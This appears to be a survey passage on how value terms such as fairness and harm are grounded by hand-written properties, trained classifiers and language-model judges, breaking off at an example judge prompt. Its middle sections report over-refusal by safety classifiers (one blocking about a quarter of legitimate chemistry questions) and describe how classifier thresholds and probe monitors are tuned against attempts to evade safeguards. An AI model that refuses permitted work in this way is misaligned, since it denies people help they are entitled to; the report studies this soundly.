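# Learned classifiers and language-model judges as groundings of value terms

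## Value words, properties and degrees of satisfaction

A value term is a word such as "fairness" or "harm", and its grounding is whatever determines which situations satisfy it, and how far. Software that has to respect fairness, privacy or safety needs such a grounding. In formal models of values, researchers wrote it by hand as a property, a condition on recorded facts that a program can check. Since about 2022, engineers have increasingly used trained models instead, commonly called learned evaluators. These include classifiers, which learn from labelled or compared examples, and judges, which are general language models that receive a case and a question and return a verdict.

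*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) takes its running example from uHelp, an app for finding help among acquaintances, such as somebody to cover a shift at work or lend chairs for a party. One community that discussed the app with its developers was made up of single mothers. Someone who knew the members could say whether that community is fair, probably by describing a person who always asks for help and never turns up to give it. A program has only a log of who asked, who offered, whom the others picked and how many tasks each volunteer did, and the word "fair" doesn't appear in it. To judge fairness, the program needs a function that takes the log and returns a yes, a no or a number, and somebody has to choose that function.

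### States, preferences and alignment

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) sets out the model that much of this work builds on. It describes the world as a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of transitions. A transition (s, a, s′) means that action a can take the world from state s to state s′. For the mutual-aid community, a state could be everything in the log at one moment, and accepting a request would be an action.

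Values come in as preferences between states. For an agent α and a value v, the number Prf(s, s′) lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if α prefers s′ to s as far as v is concerned, negative if α prefers s, and zero if α is indifferent. The model then adds norms, meaning rules that change what actions lead to. A 20% income tax, for instance, changes the state that follows payday. To find how well a norm fits a value, one applies the norm, follows the paths through the altered world, scores every step by the preference, and averages:

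Alignment of norm n with value v = (sum of Prf over every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps)

Listing all paths is infeasible in all but very small worlds, so Sierra and colleagues propose sampling some at random and cutting them to a fixed length. The result again lies between −1 and 1, and subtracting one norm's result from another's gives their relative alignment.

Sierra and colleagues use a repeated prisoner's dilemma as their example. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they gain 6 each. If both defect, they gain 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player gains nothing. The state is the pair of accumulated gains, and the value is equality. They offer four formulas for equality because, they say, people mean different things by the word. If both players have 6 and player α then defects while the other cooperates,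 the state changes from (6, 6) to (15, 6). With these numbers, the four formulas give the following results.

| What α prefers under the name of equality | Score of the move from (6, 6) to (15, 6) |
|---|---|
| More equal gains | −0.6 |
| More equal gains, only if α's own gain is not lower | +0.24 |
| Higher own gain, only if equality is not lower | +0.3 |
| Higher own gain, regardless of equality | +0.6 |

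The last formula hardly counts as a formula. The third doesn't match its description, which rules out a positive score when equality falls. Equality plainly falls in this move, yet the formula gives a positive score, because it subtracts the other player's relative gain from α's and contains no check on equality.

Which norm comes out best also depends on the formula. Sierra and colleagues compared three tax rules over 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds. When α always cooperated and the other player chose at random, a tax that rises with winnings ranked first under the first formula. It ranked last under the fourth, where having no tax ranked first.

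The first formula is inequality before a step minus inequality after it, so when these changes are averaged along a path, the intermediate terms cancel and only the start and the end remain. Nine lopsided rounds followed by one that evens everything out score the same as ten even rounds. A norm that keeps a good state good scores zero. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the model for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. In its example of a car, the rule "always drive slow" likewise gets 0 for safety, because the car never leaves the safe state, while "drive fast when safe" gets about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but a reader who saw only the zero could easily mistake it for indifference to safety.

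All of this presupposes that someone can say how a state stands with respect to the value. Sierra and colleagues tie the preference to properties. Each value v has a set of relevant properties Φ: for equality between men and women, that they receive the same salaries and that maternity and paternity leave are equal. Then

Prf(s, s′) = f( P(s ⊨ Φ), P(s′ ⊨ Φ) )

where P(s ⊨ Φ) is the probability that state s satisfies the properties. They add that defining this probability, and the function f, is "outside the scope of this paper", although the prisoner's dilemma shows by example how a preference can rest on facts about a state. Barez and Torr carry the expression over and do not specify it either. Nor is the omission peculiar to them. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, researchers often use functions that state how far a norm promotes a value but typically overlook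 their mathematical form, and it singles out an earlier version of the proposal by Sierra and colleagues as an exception.

The model leaves P unspecified, and every evaluator supplies it, whether a person wrote the evaluator or a machine learned it. Once P and f are specified, the rest of the model is arithmetic.

Sierra and colleagues describe P both as a probability and as a "degree of satisfaction", which are different quantities. P could be 0.5 because a community is known to be half fair, with some fair practices and some unfair ones, or because the community is either fair or unfair and the evidence is evenly split. The first case calls for reform, and the second for more information. A trained classifier's score is ambiguous in the same way.

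### Labels above, checkable properties below

Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, observes that the AI literature has usually specified values only by labels, without formally defining their meaning. A program can use labels and weights to rank fairness above privacy, but not to distinguish a fair state from an unfair one.

The value taxonomy of Osman and d'Inverno is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links that never form a loop, with general concepts above more specific ones. Label nodes hold abstract words such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Property nodes, which may appear only at the bottom, hold conditions that a program can check in a given state. A node can have several parents; "equal treatment", for example, belongs under both social justice and equality.

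Each node can also carry an importance, which in Osman and d'Inverno's examples runs from −1 (opposition to the value) to 1. They require that the order of the children make no difference, that children all with importance i give the parent importance i, and that raising a child's importance never lower the parent's. A parent's importance therefore has to be an average of its children's, no higher than the highest and no lower than the lowest.

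For the single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid greedy members who ask for help and never offer it. Osman and d'Inverno sketch two properties for measuring this balance. Property p1 compares a member's requests with the number of times she offered help, and p2 compares them with the number of times others chose her to help. They imagine that p2 was used first, and that some members kept volunteering but were never chosen, so the system stopped them from asking for help. Adding p1 solves this problem.

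Then the developers discussed uHelp with a community that supports older people. Its older members usually ask for help with daily tasks and do not volunteer. Nobody there regards that as unfair, although these members would violate the test of give and take more than anyone else. In these discussions, fairness came to mean a balanced division of labour among the volunteers. The corresponding property, p3, holds when the difference between the actual distribution of tasks over volunteers and a perfectly even one is below a threshold ε. The engineer chooses ε and how to measure the difference.

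The taxonomy represents this change with an added branch and new weights. The new community gives p1 and p2 an importance of 0 and p3 an importance of 0.9. In the example, the mothers then see the enlarged taxonomy, like it, and settle on 0.8 for p1 and 0.7 for p3. These weights are illustrative, but the change of meaning came out of conversations with real users. The verdict on a person who only asks went from unfair to unobjectionable under the same top-level label.

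Under this scheme the people concerned agree on the concepts and engineers define the properties. What remains is to turn the properties into a single number. Write sd(p) for the degree to which a community's behaviour satisfies property p, and I(p) for that property's importance. The formula that Osman and d'Inverno propose is

Alignment = (sum of I(p) × sd(p) over all properties) ÷ (number of properties)

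In a mutual-aid community, for example, the incentives to volunteer might work moderately well, giving p1 a satisfaction of 0.5, and the rules might spread the tasks very evenly, giving p3 a satisfaction of 0.9. If the importances of p1 and p3 are 1 and 0.5, the alignment with fairness is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475.

A community that satisfied both properties completely would score 0.75, so a score of 0.475 should not be read as "47.5% fair". Osman and d'Inverno call the formula a weighted average, but it divides by the number of properties rather than the sum of the weights, so the maximum score depends on the weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give 0.63 instead of 0.475. The example also leaves out property p2, to which the mothers give no importance. Including it with weight zero would add nothing to the sum but raise the divisor to three, lowering the score to about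 0.32. The scores are therefore useful for little beyond comparing two communities under the same taxonomy.

### A formula that runs backwards

The satisfaction degrees of 0.5 and 0.9 are stipulated. The program needs a formula for each property to compute such numbers from a log, and the formula that Osman and d'Inverno give for p1 does not match their verbal description of that property.

In words, fairness for the mothers is that "one does not ask for help more than what they volunteer". The formal definition of the taxonomy gives the same idea as an example of a property: the number of offers is larger than the number of requests. But the printed condition for p1 is

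requests ÷ offers > 1

which is true of a member who asks for more than she offers. The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same direction. With R for the ratio of requests to offers, and max R for the largest ratio that the engineer allows for,

sd(p1) = (R − 1) ÷ (max R − 1) if R is greater than 1, and R − 1 otherwise.

If max R is 5, a member with 10 requests and 2 offers has R = 5 and scores 1, while a member with 2 requests and 10 offers has R = 0.2 and scores −0.8. The greedy member whom the community wanted to keep out therefore gets the highest possible fairness score.

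This is a reading of the printed formulas, checked against the surrounding text, and not a published finding. The slip extends beyond a single symbol, because the prose beside the formulas also describes satisfaction as growing as R rises above 1. The rest of the example implies the opposite, including the story about p2, in which the system blocks volunteers whom nobody picks. Under the printed condition, a volunteer with several requests and no selections would have an unlimited ratio and would be the last to be blocked. The formula for p3 runs in the right direction. It gives 1 when the tasks are spread perfectly evenly and falls below zero once the difference exceeds ε. The general model does not depend on p1, which Osman and d'Inverno offer as a deliberately simple illustration. A version of the paper dated February 2026 still has the reversed formula.

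Dividing offers by requests, instead of the reverse, gives the generous member a score of 1 and the greedy one −0.8. But a member with 5 requests and 5 offers still scores 0, which is odd for a concept named "balanced give and take". If the mothers care about balance, the score should peak at a ratio of one and fall on either side. If they only want to keep out people who take without giving, everyone who offers at least as much as they request should get the full score. Whoever fixes the formula has to go back to the members and ask which they meant.

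So a property written by hand can still be wrong, even in a paper by specialists about how to represent values exactly. But finding the mistake took only two invented members and two divisions. The condition is one line long, and anyone can read it to see what the program will do. A trained model could contain the same reversal, and anyone who tested the right cases could detect it from the model's verdicts, but they couldn't trace it to a single readable line.

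### Equality as a Gini index

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, rely more heavily on hand-written properties. Their program searches for the tax rules that best promote a value, and the search ignores anything the property leaves out. They say that an explicit goal "grounds" the meaning of a value in a context, using the word as this report does. The goal is a function from states to numbers between −1 and 1, and the alignment of a set of norms is the expected value of that function in the system's final state. They therefore grade the outcome, whereas the earlier model averaged changes along the way. One reason they give for using goals is that the system designer keeps complete control over what the value means.

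Their toy society has 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100. The rules collect taxes into a common fund, which grows by 5% and goes back to the agents, and ten of the agents try to evade payment. For equality the function is

equality = 1 − 2 × GI

where GI is the Gini index of wealth: the average gap between two people, divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 when everyone has the same, which gives an equality of 1, and it approaches 1 when one person has everything.

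In the same model, the property for fairness is the share of tax evaders who finish in the poorest fifth of the population, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If all ten evaders end up there, fairness is at its maximum of 1, whatever has happened to the other 190 people. This property has little in common with fairness in uHelp except the name.

The Gini index is a respectable measure, and Montes and Sierra implement it correctly, but it can give the same score to a transfer that helps the poorest person and a transfer between the two richest. If four people have 10, 20, 80 and 90, the Gini index is 0.375 and equality is 0.25. Moving 4 from the richest person to the second richest gives 10, 20, 84 and 86. Moving 4 from the person with 20 to the person with 10 gives 14, 16, 80 and 90. In both cases the index falls to 0.365 and equality rises to 0.27, because a transfer that leaves the order of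 the four people unchanged affects the index only through its size and the number of ranks it crosses. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) raises this objection with millionaires and the very poor, and treats it as one instance of a wider weakness, that equality is not the same concept as fairness.

The formula does what its definition says, so the fault, if there is one, lies in using it to represent a concern about poverty. Other formulas miss other things, and Osman mentions the Palma ratio and the Theil index among the many alternatives for income inequality alone. Someone also has to decide what the chosen index counts. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) measures equity in the distribution of water between villages as 1 − GI, computed person by person, so a village of 25 inhabitants enters the calculation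 25 times. Counting each village once would have been just as easy to program and would have given small villages far more weight per head.

Researchers in this field know that translating value words into formulas is a weak point. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) says that grounding the meanings of values in a specific domain is often overlooked, and calls doing this automatically "value learning". *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that turning values into computable constructs may require simplifying them, but treats the translation as necessary.

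Osman describes an ongoing study with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona that attempts a middle way. Doctors read cases that each give a patient's condition, an action and the change that followed. They mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. An evolutionary algorithm is then meant to search for the formulas that best fit the doctors' answers. If this works, the grounding would be fitted to data and a person could still read it, though how easily would depend on the formula's length.

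### Two other uses of the word "grounding"

In 1990, Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself and not only to the people who interpret them. In work on language models, grounding an answer usually means tying its claims to retrieved documents that support them. A program can compute p3 without settling Harnad's question, and retrieved documents can fully support an answer even if nobody has decided what counts as fair.

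### Counting an evaluator's errors

A grounding can be wrong about particular cases, so it needs to be checked against a reference standard, usually human verdicts on the same cases. Suppose the value term is "harm" and an evaluator flags messages as harmful. A false positive is a message that the evaluator flags but the human raters consider harmless. A false negative is a message that the evaluator does not flag but the raters consider harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful messages that the evaluator flags, and specificity is the share of harmless messages that it does not flag.

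Sensitivity and specificity need to be considered together, because an evaluator that flags everything has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. Even when both are high, most flags can be wrong if harm is rare. For example, if 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, an evaluator with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless messages, which is 495, so only about 14% of its 575 flags are correct.

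The same test works for hand-written properties. Suppose that uHelp's members had sorted a sample of people into those who take more than they give and those who do not, and that a program had flagged as unfair everyone who fails the printed condition for p1. If the members' verdicts followed their stated idea of fairness, the program would pass every taker and flag everybody else, so its sensitivity and specificity would both be zero. A dozen labelled cases would have been enough for someone who had never seen the formula to notice the reversal.

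Human verdicts are themselves open to doubt, because two people who rate the same cases will disagree about some of them. Raw agreement, the share of cases on which they give the same answer, flatters them when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

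Suppose that two raters each call 90 of 100 messages harmless, and that they agree on 90 of the 100. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the messages on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Both raters call the same 85 messages harmless and the same 5 harmful, and only one rater flags each of the other 10. Kappa is low because they agree on only a third of the 15 messages that at least one of them calls harmful. If each rater had called half of the messages harmful, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

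## Classifiers trained on labelled or compared cases

It is hard to write a rule for "harm" as short as uHelp's test of give and take, but most people can say whether a particular message is harmful. Engineers therefore collect judged cases instead of writing a property, and train a classifier to reproduce the judgements and extend them to new cases. The trained network's output is used as P(s ⊨ Φ), the quantity that the formal models of values left open.

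### From cases to a threshold

Suppose a forum wants to train a classifier to flag harmful messages. Its engineers first collect cases, perhaps 20,000 messages from the archive, and their choice of messages settles part of what "harm" will mean. If the archive contains nothing about medicines, the classifier will extrapolate from other subjects when it labels messages about them.

Next the engineers write instructions for the raters, which may state that insults count as harm and that rude jokes between friends do not. These instructions are the closest thing in the process to a definition, but a classifier of this kind never receives them. It receives only the labels that raters produce by following or misreading them. Several raters usually label each message and the majority decides, so a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one.

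The network takes a message and returns a score s between 0 and 1. Write y = 1 for a message that the raters called harmful and y = 0 for any other. A common measure of the network's error on one message is

loss = −[ y × log s + (1 − y) × log(1 − s) ]

A harmful message with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the total. It contributes the part of the meaning that no person chose, because whatever features happen to separate the labelled messages will also determine how the network classifies unlabelled ones.

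Finally somebody picks a threshold, above which a score counts as "harmful". The messages, votes and scores below are invented.

| Message | Raters who call it harmful | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting has moved to Thursday | 0 of 5 | 0.02 |
| How much of this medicine is dangerous for a toddler? | 1 of 5 | 0.40 |
| I could kill my brother for eating my lunch | 0 of 5 | 0.55 |
| Nobody here would miss you | 4 of 5 | 0.62 |
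| This is her address, go and tell her what you think | 5 of 5 | 0.81 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier labels a parent's question and a figure of speech as harmful. At 0.6, its labels match the majority of raters on all five messages. At 0.7, it labels the cruel remark as acceptable and only the call to harass someone as harmful. The network is the same in all three cases. The threshold plays the same role as ε in the hand-written property for an even division of work, and it is the only part of a finished classifier that a person can set directly.

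### Early models of moral judgement

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset in 2020 to test whether language models could learn moral judgements in general. Its short scenarios cover justice, duties, virtues, wellbeing and everyday morality. The researchers looked for clear-cut cases and discarded those on which raters disagreed too much, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model judges contested cases.

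Many of the same researchers then used such a classifier to steer an agent. Their Jiminy Cricket environment (2021) consists of text adventure games in which people had marked the morally significant actions by hand. A model trained on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS scored each action the agent considered. If an action's immorality score passed a threshold, the program subtracted a large penalty from the action's estimated worth, and the agent usually did something else. The agent did less harm and made nearly as much progress in the games. The researchers could check this result against the hand-made markings, which did not come from the classifier.

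Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published Delphi in 2021. They compiled a large bank of everyday moral judgements from existing datasets, including ETHICS, and fine-tuned a language model on it. Delphi takes a description of almost any act and returns a short verdict such as "it's rude". It can also answer yes-or-no questions and compare two acts. Human raters accepted most of its answers, far more than they accepted from GPT-3 when it was given no examples. Users of the public demonstration soon found that adding an irrelevant phrase, such as a remark that the act would make everyone happy, could reverse a verdict.

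Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the Delphi project itself as well as to its mistakes. They argued that the training data record what some people think of some acts, but a system that answers "it's wrong" issues a norm. They also argued that combining many people's answers treats a common opinion as a correct one, and that a one-line description leaves out the circumstances on which a moral judgement depends. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi is descriptive, in that it predicts how people would judge, and that they did not mean it to advise anyone. The journal version, *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment* (2025), describes Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States. It claims better generalisation than off-the-shelf language models, and acknowledges limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases.

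Describing Delphi's outputs as predictions of American raters' judgments makes its accuracy easier to interpret, because agreement with those raters is then the right test. The description is a weaker reply to the objection when a program acts on the output. In Jiminy Cricket, for example, the penalty worked as a prohibition regardless of what the designers thought a score was.

### Safety classifiers

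Later safety classifiers are narrower. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a language model fine-tuned on conversations labelled against a short list of hazard categories. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" and the category. Llama Guard 3 and 4 keep this design with a longer list. The list is in the prompt, where a user can edit it, which makes Llama Guard similar to safeguards that read a whole policy at run time.

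Adding a category to a fixed list normally requires new labelled cases. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, replaced the human labelling with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that names permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, the rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers have the results translated and paraphrased, and add a pool of ordinary requests and answers.

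Nobody has to judge each case here, because the generating model is instructed to write it as harmful or harmless. The constitution replaces the raters' instructions, and changing its text can produce a new training set without new raters. Sharma and colleagues say that its categories make the classifiers' intended behaviour interpretable. They do, but the actual behaviour can differ, because a generated case can fail to fit its category and the trained network can still classify cases differently from the constitution.

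They trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the answer classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and a score above the threshold stopped the answer there. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the largest share of a set of attempts to evade the safeguards, subject to limits on errors with harmless material. Refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and by at most five points on OR-Bench, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful. The false-positive rate on single requests from WildChat could not exceed 5%.

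The line between harmful and harmless therefore depends partly on how many mistaken refusals the company will tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for several of their systems so that the classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat conversations. "Harmful" then means scoring as high as the top 0.1% of those conversations, and a different collection would have given a different threshold, even with the same constitution and network.

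### How often they flag harmless material

The published rates count different things.

| Constitution and material | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations (2025) | 0.38 points | Refusals added to those of the unguarded model |
| A different constitution from an earlier trial, Claude.ai traffic (2025) | about 1.74% | False positives |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, an exam-style test (2025) | 1.50% | False positives |
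| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test (2025) | 26.05% | False positives |
| Final system of 2026, Claude traffic | 0.05% | All flags |

The 0.38-point figure represents 19 of 5,000 conversations, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. It also counts every added refusal as a drawback, though some may have been justified. For the second row, Sharma and colleagues used the same improved training method with a changed constitution, and the rate on ordinary traffic was more than four times as high.

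On GPQA, the classifiers blocked about a quarter of legitimate chemistry questions. Their error rate across all users is low because few users ask such questions, but a chemistry student would be wrongly blocked much more often than the average user. As one remedy, Sharma and colleagues added more permitted categories to the constitution, so that the training data contained more harmless cases close to the restricted ones.

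The 2026 figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on real traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% and call both flag rates, though the earlier figure was a rise in refusals. This mismatch, if anything, understates their improvement. Some flagged requests would have been refused by the model anyway, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the refusals that the new classifiers would add. The improvement looks real, even if the two traffic samples differed. Neither number is strictly a false-positive rate, which would require labelling the traffic.

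Cunningham and colleagues also had their classifiers judge each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless alone and harmful in context. The final system works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations, converted to a number between 0 and 1. It adds little compute because the model has already produced those activations. In training, they average the probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that a single outlier cannot cause a whole answer to be flagged. Anything the probe flags goes to a combination of classifiers that needs more compute.

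In an earlier two-stage version, about 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. The researchers could set the first threshold low because a score above it only sent the traffic for a closer look, so a wrong flag used some extra computation but did not cause a refusal.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier with openly published weights, applies the constitutional method to a broad range of harms in many languages. Its 1,259,451 generated records consist of 440,545 harmful prompts, 216,137 ordinary harmless prompts, and 602,769 harmless prompts written to lie close to a particular line in the constitution. This last group, nearly half of the data, provides examples from which the classifier can learn what not to flag near a boundary.

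Such a mixture is good for learning the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, but it affects what a score means. Harmful prompts make up 35% of these records and usually a far smaller share of real traffic. Suppose a score of 0.95 were an accurate probability of harm for the training mixture. If 1% of real prompts were harmful, and prompts of each kind otherwise resembled those in training, a real prompt with that score would have about a 26% probability of being harmful. The threshold has to allow for this difference, which is one reason to set it using real conversations.

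### Scores from comparisons

When people rate how fair a situation is on a scale from 0 to 1, their numbers tend to mean different things. They can instead judge which of two situations is fairer, which avoids the scale. The wellbeing part of ETHICS already used ranked pairs, and multiagent systems researchers have built groundings for named values from such pairs too.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* turns comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Let A(e) be the unknown degree to which an option e serves a value. The probability that a person says e serves it better than e′ is

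P(e over e′) = exp A(e) ÷ ( exp A(e) + exp A(e′) )

Training adjusts A, here a neural network that takes an option's features as input, until these probabilities fit the stated comparisons. Each probability depends only on the difference between the two options' scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as e's score rises further above the other.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* scores two routes for a car journey. A short route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, because congestion wastes fuel. A slightly slower motorway route scores −2.1 for efficiency and −1.2 for sustainability. The city route scores 0.3 higher for efficiency, so the model gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.3)), or 0.57, that a person calls it the more efficient one. It scores 0.8 lower for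 sustainability, so the probability that a person calls it the more sustainable one is 0.31.

If efficiency matters twice as much to a driver as sustainability, the city route scores 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 and the motorway scores 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4. She therefore prefers the motorway, although the city route scores better on efficiency. According to the article, such sums depend on the units. If the efficiency scores were in hours, converting them to minutes would change the totals to −218 for the city route and −253.2 for the motorway, and the same driver would take the city route. "Twice as important" therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the scales of both scores, and comparing routes on each value separately does not fix those scales relative to each other.

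Coherence measures how well the learned scores fit what people said:

coherence = 1 − average over people of ( comparisons the score gets wrong ÷ comparisons the person stated )

The score reproduces a comparison if the model's probability falls on the same side of 0.5 as the person's answer, or if both are exactly 0.5. If someone says the city route is more efficient, the probability of 0.57 reproduces her answer as fully as 0.99 would. Coherence gives each person equal weight. If the score reproduces nine of one person's ten comparisons and one of another's two, coherence is (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.7, although the score reproduces ten of the twelve comparisons, or about 0.83.

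### Swiss train journeys

The train-route study applies this to real choices. In an existing Swiss survey, 388 travellers each chose between two train routes nine times, giving 3,492 choices. The survey described every route by travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The researchers assumed that travellers based their choices on three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. Their algorithm learns one score for each value, sorts the travellers into groups, and gives each group its own weights.

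Coherence was 1.0 for all three values in every run. However, the travellers had only said which route they would take, not which was more comfortable. The researchers produced the comparisons for each value from the features of the routes. They labelled the faster route more time-efficient, the cheaper route more cost-efficient, and a route with both fewer changes and a shorter headway more comfortable. Perfect coherence shows that the networks recovered these rules, but it isn't evidence that Swiss travellers agree about comfort. For time and cost, ranking the routes from lowest to highest travel time or price would have given the same ordering as the networks.

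The results for comfort are less clear. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter headway, and the researchers did not constrain how the network ranked them. When they put all travellers into a single group, the algorithm gave almost all of the weight to comfort and reproduced 80.7% of the travellers' choices. They suggest that the model may have exploited the unconstrained cases. If so, the "comfort" score partly measured whatever makes people choose a train, even though its coherence remained perfect.

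With three groups, the algorithm reproduced 84.5% of choices on average. It placed about 262 travellers in a group with a weight of 0.92 on comfort, about 88 in a group with weights of 0.70 on time and 0.26 on comfort, and the remaining 38 or so in a group with a weight of 0.89 on cost. The algorithm had no access to the purpose of a journey, yet 23% of the time group were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers, and shopping trips were about twice as common as average in the cost group. These differences are better evidence than the coherence figure because they come from data not used in training.

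In the supplementary experiments, a closer fit to people's choices came with less coherent value scores. A model with no values reproduced 96.4% of the choices, but its coherence for each value was around 0.5 or lower, roughly chance level. When the researchers kept the values but stopped enforcing their priority during training, the single group's fit rose from 80.7% to 89.5%, and coherence for time fell to 0.64. They conclude that people's choices are more complex than a weighted sum of three simple values, and they accept less accurate predictions so that each score still measures the value it is named after.

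Even perfect coherence does not determine a unique set of scores. Suppose one option scores 1 on a first value and 0 on a second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third lies between them on both. Scores of (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) for the third option agree equally well with every comparison within a value. But if a person ranks the third option last overall, only (0.3, 0.3) fits, because no weights put (0.3, 0.7) below both of the others. The study uses this example to explain why it learns scores and weights together. Learning them together also means that people's overall preferences help decide how much fairness or comfort an option has, which the weights were not supposed to affect.

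### One meaning, different weights

The method assumes that a society shares one grounding and that its members differ only in how much each value matters to them. The 2025 study acknowledges that this assumption may fail in multicultural societies. The article with the car journey says that the assumption "need not be the case" in general, and gives the example of fairness, which meant different things to uHelp's two communities.

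Suppose that those two communities are equally large and that everyone compares the same two weeks. In the first week, some members only ask for help, and the volunteers share the tasks evenly. In the second, everybody gives and takes, but a few volunteers do most of the work. The single mothers consider the second week fairer, and the community around older people considers the first fairer. A single fairness score can rank only one of the weeks higher, so it matches half of the answers and coherence cannot exceed 0.5. Low coherence would show that the communities disagree, provided that people had stated the comparisons themselves.

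If nobody checked the coherence, the weights would give a false picture of the dispute. The model does not allow negative weights, so if the fairness score came to match the mothers' meaning, the best fit for the other community would put almost no weight on fairness. Its members would seem not to care about fairness, when in fact they care but mean something else by the word. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy handled the same case by adding a property, which kept the difference in meaning visible.

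Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to sequences of actions, scoring each sequence as the sum of its steps' scores. They assume a "near-consensus" about what values mean and cite medicine as a real example. Their experiments use 15 simulated agents in a world of firefighters and 28 in a world of cars. All the agents judge by the same built-in scores, so the experiments can't test the assumption.

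The experiments test whether a learned grounding carries over to new comparisons. The researchers held back half of each agent's comparisons, and the new method's coherence on these ranged from 0.75 for comfort in the car world to 0.97 for professionalism in the firefighter world. The 2025 method reached between 0.63 and 0.86. The new method does better partly because it keeps collecting comparisons during training, using behaviour that its own agents have just produced. The 2025 method's scores led to incompetent behaviour in both worlds, even though they had reproduced about 86% of the held-back comparisons in the firefighter world. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest future research on groundings that differ between agents.

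### Scoring actions described in words

*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to score actions described in ordinary language. The network reads a domestic scene and a possible action, then returns a number from −1 (contradicts the value) to 1 (serves it) for each of curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. The training set has 11,938 scenes and 100,255 actions. GPT-4 wrote them and supplied the scores, and a second GPT-4 session checked which values each text involved. Four people then reviewed the results and removed implausible ones.

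On test scenes, 66.7% of the network's scores fell within 0.2 of the reference score and 40% within 0.05. The best general language model in the comparison, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached 51.6% and 25.6%. The reference scores come from the same process as the training data, so the network has mainly learned to reproduce GPT-4's judgments of fairness or intimacy, subject to review by four people. The general models had no examples from which to learn that scale. In a separate study, 40 people ranked actions in 11 scenes, and Luo and colleagues report that their system's rankings were closer to these people's than those of GPT-5 and other models. This study tests how well the system predicts people's choices, which it could do even if its fairness scores were inaccurate.

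A written formula then combines the scores with a person's priorities. It adds 0.7 times the action's score to 0.3 times a measure of how closely the size of the score, ignoring its sign, matches the importance the person gives to the value. For someone who rates fairness at the maximum, the result is about 1.0 for a completely fair action, 0 for a neutral one and −0.4 for a completely unfair one. The formula therefore penalises an unfair action less than half as much as it rewards a fair one for this person.

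## Language models that judge cases against a written definition

uHelp's second community meant something different by fairness than the first. A classifier trained on the first community's verdicts would have needed new labelled cases to reflect this, whereas a language-model judge would have needed only a new paragraph, because the definition is normally part of its prompt.

### The parts of a judge

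The following prompt, invented for illustration, asks about one member of the single mothers' community.

> Decide whether a member of a mutual-aid group is acting fairly. "Fair" means that a member gives about as much help as she takes. An offer counts as help given even if nobody accepted it.
>
> In March, Ana asked for help six times and offered it twice. She broke her wrist on the 9th.
>
> Explain your reasoning in two sentences, then answer "fair", "unfair" or "cannot tell".

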